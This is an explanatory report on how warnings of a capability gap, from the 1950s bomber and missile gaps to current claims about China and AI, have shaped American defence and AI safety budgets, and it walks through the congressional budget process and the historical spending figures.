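# How warnings of a capability gap influence defence and AI safety funding

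## What is a capability-gap warning, and how can it reach a budget?

A capability-gap warning is a public or official claim that a rival leads, or will soon lead, in a technology that matters for power. The best-known American case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when politicians and military officers said the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range missiles. Today the technology is often artificial intelligence (AI) and the rival is usually China. People who issue such warnings generally want a government to fund weapons, military AI, or sometimes AI safety, which is the work of testing AI systems and keeping them reliable and under control.

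Two examples come from a single event, the Reagan National Defense Forum in California in December 2026. President Trump asked Congress for a $1.5 trillion defence budget "because China and other countries are developing at an enormous pace", according to Fakti.bg's *Trump calls for $1.5 trillion for the US military*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted American companies to "leapfrog in superintelligence or risk peril", in the words that Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* quoted. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people.)

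Warnings of this kind usually run three claims together:

- The rival has more now. Intelligence agencies can in principle settle this by counting.
- The rival will have more by a given date. This is a forecast, and it depends on the rival's plans and on what one's own side does in the meantime.
- More money would close the difference. This concerns one's own factories, laboratories and staff, and hardly concerns the rival at all.

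A rival can be well ahead in a field where extra money would achieve little because engineers are scarce. It can also be behind today but on course to lead in five years. Trump's sentence was about pace. It gave no current count and no date, and the $1.5 trillion figure introduced the remedy. Hegseth's "leapfrog" suggests that someone else is ahead, but he did not say who or by how much. A listener who accepts that China is moving fast may also accept the price, although the price needs its own evidence.

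### Who warns, and what they stand to gain

*Past as Prelude* (Masiello, 1991), a thesis on Cold War defence policy, describes American defence budgets since 1945 as based first on an estimate of Soviet capabilities and intentions, weighed against what the economy could bear. Anyone who could change that estimate could therefore influence the budget. Masiello identifies the armed services as the most vocal constituency for defence money. They compete with one another over weapons, missions and size, so a bomber gap helps the air force in a way that a tank gap would not. Defence spending also brings orders to contractors and jobs to the districts of members of Congress. Officers, companies, legislators and outside experts form temporary alliances around individual weapons.

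Other senders have less direct interests in a warning. An intelligence agency probably takes more blame for missing a rival's real lead than for reporting a false one. A commission has little to show for its work unless Congress acts on its advice. Candidates can use a warning to attack the party in office, and scientists may gain research grants, or attention for a danger they sincerely fear. These interests don't make a warning false, but they are a reason to check it, and secrecy makes checking hard. Masiello notes that fear of compromising national security limits public debate on defence, and that critics blame this for unwise programmes.

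### From the request to the authorization

The American budget year has a fixed order, although Congress seldom keeps to its dates. It starts in the executive branch, where the services and agencies argue for their shares. The president then sends Congress a budget request, normally in early February, for the fiscal year (FY) that begins on 1 October. For FY2027 the Pentagon wanted $1,100 billion through the ordinary annual process and $350 billion through a special procedure called reconciliation, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The $1.5 trillion in the speeches also covers defence work elsewhere, such as the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons programmes.)

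At this step a warning can raise the total, the amount for a single programme, or both, and it has to persuade only the president and a fairly small number of officials. The increase can be very large. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that develops and buys drones, received $225.9 million in FY2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the administration requested $54.6 billion for FY2027, roughly 240 times as much. Only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget.

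Congress then considers the request twice, in separate committees and separate laws. An authorization sets up a programme and states how much the government may spend on it, and an appropriation provides the money. The defence authorization is the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) sets out its stages. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees open with "posture hearings", at which the defense secretary and senior officers testify on the request. Subcommittees then hold hearings on narrower subjects, such as the army's ground vehicles. A general statement about China at a posture hearing bears on the total budget, while an officer who tells a subcommittee that a rival's missile has a longer range is arguing for a particular programme.

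The next step is markup, when committee members debate a draft bill and vote on changes. The House committee has often required any amendment that raises spending on one item to include a cut elsewhere, so a warning that succeeds there tends to move money between programmes without increasing the total. The Senate committee mostly marks up bills in closed session, which lets members discuss secret estimates but makes it hard for outsiders to tell which warning swayed them.

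The full House and Senate can still amend single items on the floor, but the final vote is on the whole bill, and disputes unrelated to any capability gap can decide it. The House passed its FY2027 NDAA in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, a motion to move the bill forward got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives two reasons for the Democrats' opposition, neither of them about whether China was ahead: the war with Iran, and a large defence total alongside cuts to other programmes.

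### Why an authorized sum may never arrive

Congress can fund a programme below its authorized amount or not at all, even where the authorization reads "not less than" a certain sum (Saturno, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, 2023). The shortfall happens because Congress sets spending ceilings before the appropriations bills are written. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), Congress first fixes a total for the whole budget, through a budget resolution or a statute, and divides it among committees. The Appropriations Committees divide their share among twelve subcommittees, each with a ceiling, and the subcommittees then write the bills. Members can block an amendment that would break a ceiling.

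A warning about the general danger must therefore have its effect before the total budget is set. Once the ceilings are in place, a warning about one programme can increase its funding only if something else under the same ceiling gets less.

In an invented example, Congress authorizes $100 million a year for a new AI testing office. The subcommittee that would fund it has a spending ceiling of $10 billion, and existing programmes already take $9.97 billion. That leaves $30 million for the office unless the subcommittee cuts something else. If Congress passes no new appropriation and only extends last year's spending, the office gets nothing, because it did not exist last year. In either case, the $100 million authorization stays in the law, and newspapers may keep quoting that figure.

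The Congressional Research Service calls the NDAA a fairly reliable indicator of what Congress will later appropriate for particular programmes. But Saturno points out that authorization and appropriations acts often divide up the budget differently, which can make it difficult to match an authorized sum to an appropriated one.

### Continuing resolutions and reconciliation

The appropriations committees do their own detailed work. The House Appropriations Committee's *Recess Rewind* (2026) counts more than 250 amendments debated across its twelve FY2027 bills, and the committee had sent all twelve to the full House by 24 June. Delays usually come after the bills leave committee. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin.

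If Congress has not passed the Pentagon's annual funding by 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps spending near last year's level. According to CSIS, the Pentagon began 21 of the 27 fiscal years since FY2000 under a continuing resolution or a government shutdown. Under a continuing resolution, the Pentagon may not start new programmes or raise production rates unless Congress writes in an exception, called an "anomaly". This can delay the response to a gap warning, because such warnings often recommend something new.

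So officials use warnings to compete for exceptions, one programme at a time. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome missile-defence project, warned that work could halt in October without funding. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that by early December the White House was asking for $5 billion for Golden Dome in a stopgap spending bill lasting until 31 March. Representative Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat, expected the exceptions to lift defence spending above its FY2026 level, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*.

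Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority, outside the annual appropriations, once both chambers have agreed on a budget resolution. A warning then has to convince only one party, if that party controls both chambers, and it can add a large sum to the total at once. In July 2025, Republicans used reconciliation to provide about $157 billion for defence. In the second attempt, the House budget resolution allowed $60 billion of the $350 billion requested. On 5 December 2026, with Democrats due to take over both chambers in January, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, ruled out reconciliation for the coming year, as Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense* reported.

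That left the programmes in the $350 billion needing money from the ordinary budget. The Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, had already conceded in an interview for Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026) that this would mean cutting other things or deferring them to FY2028. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that moved nearly $69 billion into the ordinary budget, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The draft gives Golden Dome $9.4 billion, compared with only $400 million in the administration's ordinary request, and gives DAWG an additional $3 billion. Its total, $1.072 trillion, is about the same as that of the House bill, which followed the administration's ordinary request, so other items must have received less than the administration requested. Military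 pay is probably one of them, since the Senate draft raises it by 3.6 per cent and the administration proposed 5 to 7.

### What counts as military AI, and as AI safety

Military AI spending covers AI software, the computers that run it, and weapons and vehicles that use it to act with some independence. How much of this to count is a matter of choice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, surveyed 39 defence organizations and found no consistent definition of AI and no common method of tracking it. GAO's *DOD Should Improve Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance* (2022) reports that the main reason is that AI is usually part of another system, and the budget documents did not list it separately. The Pentagon's 2021 baseline inventory found 685 budget accounts that included AI work, but it left out classified projects and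 operations and maintenance costs, and it could not provide a total. Officials at five agencies, including Defense, have since told GAO that AI pricing and overall cost are a challenge when they buy it.

Published figures differ accordingly. RealClearInvestigations' *Pentagon Has No Clear Plan For $1.8 Billion AI Budget* (2024) used a narrow count, while GovWin, a market-research service, used a broad one in *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (RDT&E is research, development, test and evaluation). CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reported that the Pentagon first included its own heading for AI and autonomy in the FY2026 request.

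| Fiscal year | Amount | What the figure includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.8 billion (received) | Money specifically for AI | RealClearInvestigations |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion (requested) | The full cost of every programme that uses AI even in part | GovWin |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion (requested) | AI and autonomy, of which $9.4 billion is for aerial drones | CDO Magazine |
| 2027 | $102.5 billion (requested through reconciliation) | Drones, defences against drones, logistics, $46 billion of AI computing infrastructure | Department of War |

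Budget figures show a meaningful trend only when the same people count the same things each year. GovWin's figures for FY2024 and FY2025 are almost the same, so in a single year the broad count was more than eleven times the narrow one. The sevenfold rise from the FY2026 figure to the FY2027 figure partly reflects the inclusion of leased logistics sites and anti-drone defences for more than 250 locations.

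AI safety funding is money for testing AI systems, for research on keeping them reliable and under control, and for the public bodies that do this work. The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a parent agency can fund such an office from a general account without giving it a separate budget line. Safety research is also hard to separate from other research, because work that makes a system more reliable often makes it more useful too. Weapons budgets can include testing without listing it separately. None of the four programme lines in the FY2027 technology request is labelled safety or testing, yet the $4.5 billion for drones that work together includes tests of their control software. Some of that money could count as AI safety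 funding, but only under a broad definition, because the tests serve to get the drones working.

### How to tell whether a warning changed anything

For a warning to have caused a rise in spending, it must have come before the decision, and the decision must differ from what would have happened anyway. DAWG's funding shows how much the apparent effect depends on the comparison chosen. In September 2026 Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who works on the Pentagon's drone effort, warned that its momentum would wane if it got nothing in FY2027. Strictly, this was a warning about a stalled programme and did not involve a rival. Two months later the Senate draft added $3 billion, so the timing fits. That sum is more than thirteen times the previous year's $225.9 million, but about a twentieth of the full request of $54.6 billion.

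Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. Comparing the bill with the request shows only what Congress changed, so it misses the effect of any warning that had already influenced the president's request. Comparing the bill with last year's spending includes that earlier effect, but also the effects of inflation, the war with Iran and everything else that happened in between.

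It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the warning. The Senate committee's Republican majority said it moved the $69 billion to make funding stable and predictable, and House appropriators had called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". If those were the reasons, DAWG might have received much the same money had Marks said nothing. Better evidence would come from similar programmes that nobody had raised a warning about, or from allied countries that heard the same warning and budgeted differently. A spending plan from before the warning is probably the most useful guide, provided the officials who wrote it had not already seen the intelligence behind the warning.

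## Did the bomber and missile gap warnings raise American defence spending?

In the 1950s, American officials and politicians raised alarms about Soviet bombers and then about Soviet long-range missiles. Both alarms relied on forecasts that turned out to be far too high. Defence spending rose, but by much less than those raising the alarms wanted. In 1957 the House of Representatives even cut the budget while its own committee was warning that the Soviet Union was catching up.

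### The bomber gap

In April 1954, American air attachés at a rehearsal for Moscow's May Day air show counted 12 to 20 new long-range jet bombers, a type the United States called the Bison. Air Force intelligence inferred that the factory had built 25 to 40. On 13 July 1955, at the Aviation Day display, the attachés counted 28, and the Air Force again assumed that about twice as many existed.

A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, which Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the period, describes how forecasts of Soviet bomber numbers then rose. In the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies jointly forecast that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800.

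The display may have been a trick. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), the same ten aircraft flew past six times, so observers counted 60. Kaplan reports only that some analysts later suspected the planes had circled twice, which nobody confirmed. The sightings were a small part of the forecast. Air Force analysts had arrived at about 500 bombers by estimating the floor space of the one Bison factory, assuming two shifts of workers and steadily improving efficiency, and adding a second factory that they expected the Soviets to build. The result looked right because American targeting studies had already concluded that the Soviets would need roughly 500 bombers to destroy their targets in the United States.

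Economists at the CIA, who knew Soviet factory markings from other industries, then looked at the tail numbers in photographs of Bison bombers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently making bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so the Air Force's production figure was about double the real one. The Air Force, whose share of the budget depended partly on the answer, replied that the sample was too small. The CIA's economists were sure of their case by 1957, but Congress had held its main debate about bombers in 1956.

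### Extra bomber money in 1956

Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat with presidential ambitions, had been the first secretary of the Air Force. His subcommittee began hearings on airpower in April 1956 and heard 100 witnesses. The best known was General Curtis LeMay, head of the Strategic Air Command, which flew the American nuclear bombers. LeMay testified that the Soviet Union would be the stronger side from 1958 on and might therefore feel that it should attack. The subcommittee's majority concluded that the Soviet Union was already ahead in heavy jet bombers and was building them faster (*The Symington Subcommittee’s Airpower Findings*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1957). The two Republican members dissented (*Dissenting View of Symington Airpower Report*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1957).

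Congress was meanwhile working on the budget for FY1957, which began on 1 July 1956. LeMay wanted another $3.8 billion, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. Senate Democrats proposed $1.16 billion for the Air Force, and Republicans offered $500 million as a compromise. The Press' *U.S. Air Force Budget* (1956) reported that Defense Secretary Charles Wilson called the Democrats' effort "phony" on 21 June. Wilson said he would have asked for the money if he had thought it necessary. He also disputed the comparison behind the warning. The American B-52 flew higher and farther than the Bison, and the Soviets had no tankers to refuel bombers in flight, so Bisons could reach only a limited number of American targets unless their crews flew one-way missions.

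Five days later, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > Senate > Vote 172*, the Senate voted 47 to 42 against an amendment to reduce the funds for aircraft and Air Force operations. It then voted nearly $1 billion more for the Air Force than the administration had sought. The Press editorial *U.S. Vote For Air Power* (1956) found this surprising, because members of Congress usually cut large spending bills in an election year to show voters that they were careful with taxes.

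The final law added less money than the Senate vote suggests. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1955-1956* (Condit, 1998), an official history, puts the extra money for B-52s at $800 million. But the whole defence appropriation, $34.7 billion, was only about $551 million (1.6 per cent) above the request, so Congress must have cut roughly $250 million from other items.

Condit attributes the bomber money directly to LeMay's testimony. This is unusually good evidence that a warning changed a budget, especially because the Air Force's own chief of staff had not endorsed LeMay's request. Still, the administration had recently raised planned B-52 production on its own, to a peak of 20 a month in early 1958, so some of the extra bombers might have come later anyway. Congress also did not always get what it voted money for. The previous year it had added $46 million to keep the Marine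 Corps at 215,000 men, and Wilson declined to spend all of it.

### The cut of 1957

Symington's findings, in print by February 1957, included testimony from the heads of the army, navy and air force that the services would together need about $48 billion for FY1958. President Eisenhower asked for $36.1 billion.

On 21 May the House Appropriations Committee recommended $33.5 billion, a cut of $2.59 billion, or 7 per cent. The Press' *Dollars for Defence* (1957) gives the committee's reasons. The military threat seemed "somewhat abated", partly because of unrest in Soviet satellite countries, yet Soviet concentration on arms was "closing the gap" with the United States. These statements are compatible, because a rival can be catching up and still be less likely to attack this year. The committee had also learned that the estimate of Soviet heavy bomber production was lower than the one it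 used in 1956. The estimate of American B-52 production had fallen too, despite the extra $800 million.

About half of the cut was bookkeeping, which Eisenhower was willing to accept because it took nothing out of the Pentagon's plans for the year. He fought for the other $1.2 billion, according to Time's *Sunshine & Battle Cloud*. The Senate Appropriations Committee then approved a $34.5 billion bill that restored nearly $1 billion. The real reduction was therefore much smaller than the headline figure, and most of it lasted only a few weeks. Even so, the House had been prepared to cut more than twice the net amount Congress had added the year before.

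Eisenhower's officials were also looking for savings. Time's *The Squeeze* reported that missiles, electronics and wages were all costing more, so Wilson had ordered the forces to shed 100,000 men, which saved almost $200 million. Fairchild's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, the next volume of the official history, records a National Security Council meeting on 25 July, ten weeks before Sputnik. Wilson gave the council, the president's main forum on defence and foreign policy, a longer-term plan to cut the forces from 2.8 million men to 2.2 million by mid-1961. Eisenhower said that, barring an emergency or a major change in the world or the economy, he would hold defence spending to $38 billion a year for the rest of his term. That figure is a useful baseline because it predates Sputnik.

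### Sputnik and the Gaither Report

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The United States had not yet done so. On 4 October a Soviet rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and on 3 November another launched a second satellite, carrying a dog. Unlike the supposed Soviet lead in bombers, this lead in testing and heavy rockets was real, but it showed little about how many missiles the Soviets would build or when.

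Four days after the second launch, the National Security Council heard the Gaither Report. Eisenhower had asked a panel of outside experts under H. Rowan Gaither to study early warning and the protection of civilians, but the panel was more worried about American bombers, which a surprise missile attack could destroy on their airfields. It wanted crews put on alert and aircraft spread over more bases immediately. It then wanted 600 ICBMs by mid-1963, compared with 130 under existing programmes, and eighteen submarines carrying the navy's new Polaris missile by 1965. The most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and the rest, including fallout shelters across the country, another $25 billion. The total was almost $9 billion a year, nearly a quarter of Eisenhower's $38 billion for defence. The report was secret, but newspapers were soon discussing it.

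The intelligence agencies raised their forecasts at the same time. On 10 December 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union would have 100 operational ICBMs by mid-1960 and 500 two or three years after that. Kaplan argues that no solid evidence supported the figure of 500. In his account, Air Force intelligence took the number from the discredited bomber forecast and reused it for missiles.

### What Eisenhower agreed to spend

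In mid-November 1957 the armed services submitted about twenty emergency proposals, costing $4 to $5 billion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of service heads, endorsed a dozen, costing around $1.5 billion. The administration asked Congress for $1.27 billion on top of the FY1958 budget and got $1.26 billion.

A second round followed in the spring. Each chief accepted nearly all of his own service's requests and slashed the others'. The Army, for example, wanted $682 million for its Nike-Zeus anti-missile system but would allow the Air Force only $24 million for Minuteman, a new ICBM that was easier to keep ready for launch. If every chief had got what he asked for his own service, the total would have exceeded $3.2 billion. On 3 April 1958 the administration requested $1.59 billion.

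Eisenhower objected partly because of the cost. Officials at the Treasury, the Bureau of the Budget and the Council of Economic Advisers had told him that even a large part of the Gaither programme would require sharp tax increases or heavy borrowing. In National Security Council minutes published online by ICAAD, an advocacy group, Vice President Nixon predicted strong pressure in Congress for a crash missile programme, and Eisenhower asked, with a smile, which party was likely to propose the tax increase.

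Eisenhower also thought the existing forces were sufficient. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told him early in 1959 that the Strategic Air Command was four times the size of its Soviet counterpart. A few hundred Soviet missiles would not change the balance if enough bombers could take off. So he approved the cheaper measures that protected the bombers and repeatedly enlarged the missile programmes. He refused to put Nike-Zeus into production, although a Pentagon study group had recommended it in November 1958.

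These decisions changed what the money bought more than they changed the total. In December 1957 the Pentagon had money for thirteen squadrons of Atlas and Titan ICBMs. Eisenhower raised this to twenty in December 1958 and twenty-seven in January 1960. The Polaris programme grew from three submarines to fourteen. A planned cut in manpower still went ahead. In August 1957, before Sputnik, Wilson had set a target of 2.5 million men for June 1959, and the forces almost met it, with 2,504,000. He had also proposed a deeper cut, to 2.2 million by June 1961, but in June 1960 the total was still nearly 2.48 million. The alarm may have helped to stop a reduction that would otherwise have continued.

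### Civilian money after Sputnik

The government also put money into civilian agencies and schools. In late 1957 Time reported that the federal government would pay to speed up the training of young scientists, and that Neil McElroy, Wilson's successor as defense secretary, would appoint a single manager for new outer-space projects. McElroy's plan became the Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA), which the Pentagon set up in February 1958. That September Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided student loans and money for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened in October.

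The Pentagon's totals exclude NASA and the education act, so they show only part of Sputnik's effect. Spending on these two programmes did not depend on how many ICBMs the Soviets had. Voters and legislators could see that a Soviet satellite had reached orbit first, and could conclude that the country needed more engineers, without believing the missile forecasts. The administration planned to fund part of this spending by cutting or deferring other civilian spending, such as that on rivers and harbours.

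### The forecasts and the missiles

In an essay reprinted by Bird and Bird, two CIA historians compared the later forecasts with the number of launchers that analysts eventually established. The "joint" columns below give the view of most of the intelligence agencies, including the CIA. The Air Force dissented in both estimates, but in February 1960 it disagreed only about the years after mid-1961.

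| Date | Joint forecast, Feb 1960 | Air Force forecast, Feb 1960 | Joint forecast, June 1961 | Air Force forecast, June 1961 | Launchers deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 300 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |

The forecasts for mid-1961 were the worst. In February 1960 the CIA and the Air Force both expected at least 35 times as many Soviet ICBM launchers as there turned out to be. In June 1961 the Air Force still estimated that there were at least 120, but there were four. The army and navy, which had no ICBMs to promote, came closest, with "a few" for mid-1961 and 50 to 100 for the following year. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* counts two Soviet ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960, while the CIA's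 table lists four launchers, a small difference compared with forecasts in the hundreds.

All the agencies had missed the Soviet decision to deploy very few of the first Soviet ICBMs, which the Americans called the SS-6, while developing smaller missiles. The SS-6 worked well for launching satellites, but it was huge and needed a fuel that could not stay in the rocket for long, so it was a poor weapon. American analysts saw the SS-6 tests continue and assumed that a large force would follow.

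### From what the Soviets could build to what they probably would

The early forecasts estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could have if it tried its hardest. Analysts worked out the floor space of missile factories from photographs, assumed that the Soviets would use it efficiently and improve with practice, and added further factories once the first had reached full output. Politicians then compared the estimate with the number of missiles the United States had scheduled, which made a gap almost inevitable. In 1959 McElroy testified on this basis that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

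Thomas Gates, who followed McElroy as defense secretary, announced a different method of estimating Soviet missile strength on 13 January 1960, at the opening of the hearings on the FY1961 budget. New information had allowed American intelligence, "for the first time, to estimate the probable Soviet ICBM inventory", he said in testimony printed in the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1961* (1960). He expected the Soviets to have a moderate lead in missiles at times during the next three years, largest in 1962. But he saw no gap in deterrence, because he believed enough American forces would survive even a surprise attack with every Soviet missile to retaliate.

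The new information came largely from counting test flights. A panel of engineers and officers advising the CIA had expected the Soviets to make 30 to 40 ICBM tests in all by July 1959. When the panel met that August, the Soviets had made 25. It concluded that they were working at a deliberate pace rather than running a crash programme. CIA analysts had also calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, but they found no sign of such an effort.

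Gates's method was sounder than the old one, but its first results were still badly wrong. The February 1960 estimate, the first to use it, gave a range of 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. This range still depended on factory output, with the low figure based on one plant and the high figure on two. The analysts had tried to estimate what the Soviets would probably do without knowing about the one decision that determined it.

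The lower number also came at a bad time, at the start of an election year and in support of the administration's own budget. On 29 January Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by demanding to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, replied that the estimate had changed because the evidence had improved. The senators were sceptical, and Dulles left angry enough to order a new effort on the missile problem. For FY1961 the administration asked for $39.3 billion for the services, and Congress voted $40.5 billion, over 3 per cent more. The missile gap was surely one reason. But in May 1960 the Soviets had shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit meeting had collapsed, and either event could have persuaded some members to vote for more.

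### The 1960 campaign and Kennedy's budgets

Several Democrats who wanted the presidency in 1960, including Symington, Johnson and John F. Kennedy, had warned about the gap. In October Kennedy said on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. Greg Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, does not mainly blame Kennedy for his figures, since the intelligence agencies had supplied numbers they later reduced. But he notes that Kennedy chose the Air Force's numbers over those Eisenhower's officials gave him in open and closed hearings.

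By then, evidence was arriving that the Soviet Union had no lead in missiles. The United States had probably been ahead since 1959. In August 1960 the first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles. By the summer, satellite pictures were showing that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites. An estimate of 21 September 1961 put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high but low enough to settle the argument. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a gap, published the gist of the estimate.

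Bird and Bird trace the U-2 and the spy satellites partly to political pressure on Eisenhower to find out what the Soviets really had. On this view, the gap warnings helped secure funding for the reconnaissance that later showed they were wrong.

Kennedy had already changed the defence budget by then. In March 1961 he asked Congress for more money, partly to speed up Polaris and Minuteman. In a television address on 25 July he asked for another $3.2 billion because Khrushchev was threatening the Western position in Berlin. Much of the July increase was for non-nuclear weapons and equipment, and it had little to do with ICBMs.

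The March changes are harder to attribute to the missile gap. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap and the new estimate was six months away, but his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, was already casting doubt on the gap at a press briefing in February. Kennedy's administration also delayed Nike-Zeus, restricted the large Titan II missile and dropped the B-70 bomber, economies that a frightened government would probably have avoided. Fairchild points out that the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group had suggested much the same course in December 1960, after comparing the weapons for cost, accuracy and vulnerability. Kennedy might have chosen more Minuteman and Polaris missiles on those grounds alone.

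### How much of the rise came from the alarms?

Actual spending in the Eisenhower years can be compared with two earlier plans. In June 1956 Wilson gave the Joint Chiefs planning figures for the next three budgets, based on the Chiefs' own estimate of what the current forces would cost. In July 1957 Eisenhower set a limit of $38 billion.

| Fiscal year | Planning figure, June 1956 | Eisenhower's limit, July 1957 | Voted by Congress |
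|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $39 billion | $38 billion | $39.8 billion |
| 1960 | $40 billion | $38 billion | $39.9 billion |
| 1961 | – | $38 billion | $40.5 billion |

Compared with the 1956 projections that Condit reports, Sputnik and the missile gap seem to have added almost nothing to defence spending. The Joint Chiefs had expected costs to rise because new weapons were expensive, and costs rose. But this comparison probably understates the effect. The 1956 projection for FY1958 was $38 billion, and Eisenhower requested only $36.1 billion. Without Sputnik, he would very likely have requested less than the projections for later years too.

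The 1957 limit is the better guide, since it was the president's own decision and came just before the shock. The increase over that limit is about $2 billion a year, or 5 to 7 per cent, in addition to the $1.26 billion that Congress added for FY1958. The comparison is rough, because Eisenhower's limit applied to spending, while Congress votes money that agencies may spend over several years. It also attributes to the missile alarm the effects of everything else that happened after July 1957, including crises over Berlin and Taiwan and the general rise in prices, so $2 billion is closer to a maximum than a best guess. The Gaither panel had wanted an increase more than four times as large.

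Some of that money would have been well spent however many missiles the Soviets had. Thielmann regards the gap as a myth but calls the first response to the Gaither Report a necessary and overdue adjustment. The case for this is strongest for the bombers. At the start of 1958, the Strategic Air Command had more than 1,600 bombers and could get 157 of them into the air with between thirty minutes and two hours of warning. The Pentagon expected to raise this to 517 within a year. Once the Soviets had any ICBMs, bombers crowded onto a few airfields were vulnerable, so even a correct forecast would have justified spreading them out, although less urgently.

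That argument applies to only some of the missiles the United States ordered. Eisenhower had given the ICBM programme the highest research priority in September 1955, two years before Sputnik, so the country would have had Atlas and Titan missiles anyway. The alarm affected how many it bought and how soon. In January 1960, when the Soviet Union had at most a handful of launchers, Eisenhower approved twenty-seven squadrons, more than twice the number planned in December 1957. If planners had known how few launchers the Soviet Union had, they would have had good reason to buy fewer of these first missiles and wait for Minuteman, which was cheaper to keep ready and easier to protect.

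## Does general political feeling or detailed review set the defence budget?

General political feeling has influenced the size of the American defence budget more than detailed review has, but detailed review has had more influence on what the money buys. General political feeling here means voters' and legislators' sense that defence as a whole needs more or less money. In detailed review, committees, their staff and auditors examine the budget programme by programme.

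Broadly, political feeling sets the total budget and detailed review shapes the individual programmes, though some public alarms have concerned a single weapon and committee work has sometimes changed the total. This division helps explain how a general warning of a capability gap can succeed with little evidence, since Congress sets the total before it examines the programmes.

### The budget for fiscal 1950

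In 1948 Defense Secretary James Forrestal wanted about $18 billion for defence in fiscal year 1950, according to Time's *Background For War*. President Truman held him to a ceiling and asked Congress for $14.2 billion, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1962).

The main decision on the budget's size came before any committee had examined the figures. Forrestal and Truman had differed by nearly $4 billion, while the House and Senate later differed by about half a billion. In Masiello's figures, which are on a slightly different basis, the request was $13.25 billion, the House voted $13.27 billion and the Senate $12.73 billion.

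Warner Schilling's study of that budget, the first part of *Strategy, politics, and defense budgets* by Schilling, Hammond and Snyder (1962), attributes the narrow range to a "climate of opinion". Officials and legislators shared assumptions about what the economy could bear and what kind of danger the Soviet Union posed. These assumptions kept much larger budgets out of serious discussion, so Congress never had to reject one. General George Marshall, then the army's chief of staff, had told an audience of historians in December 1939 that in a democracy "military policy is dependent on public opinion" (quoted in the foreword to Rearden's *The Formative Years, 1947-1950*, 1984).

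The political climate that held down US defence spending survived a real warning, the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The test ended the American nuclear monopoly, yet Truman's next defence request, in January 1950, was lower than the last, at $13.5 billion. North Korea invaded South Korea that June, and the war raised the budget ceiling within months. The request for FY1952 came to $57.7 billion, but some of that money paid for the fighting, so the increase is not a clean measure of political feeling.

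Schilling's idea is hard to test on one budget. If nobody in Congress proposes $18 billion, an observer can always say the political climate ruled it out. A better test would measure opinion independently of the budget.

### What voters wanted in 1980

*Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* (Bartels, 1991) measures public opinion on defence spending by congressional district. It uses the 1980 National Election Study, an academic survey that asked people in 108 districts whether defence spending should fall or rise. They answered on a seven-point scale, which Bartels renumbered from –3 (greatly decrease) to +3 (greatly increase) and averaged for each district.

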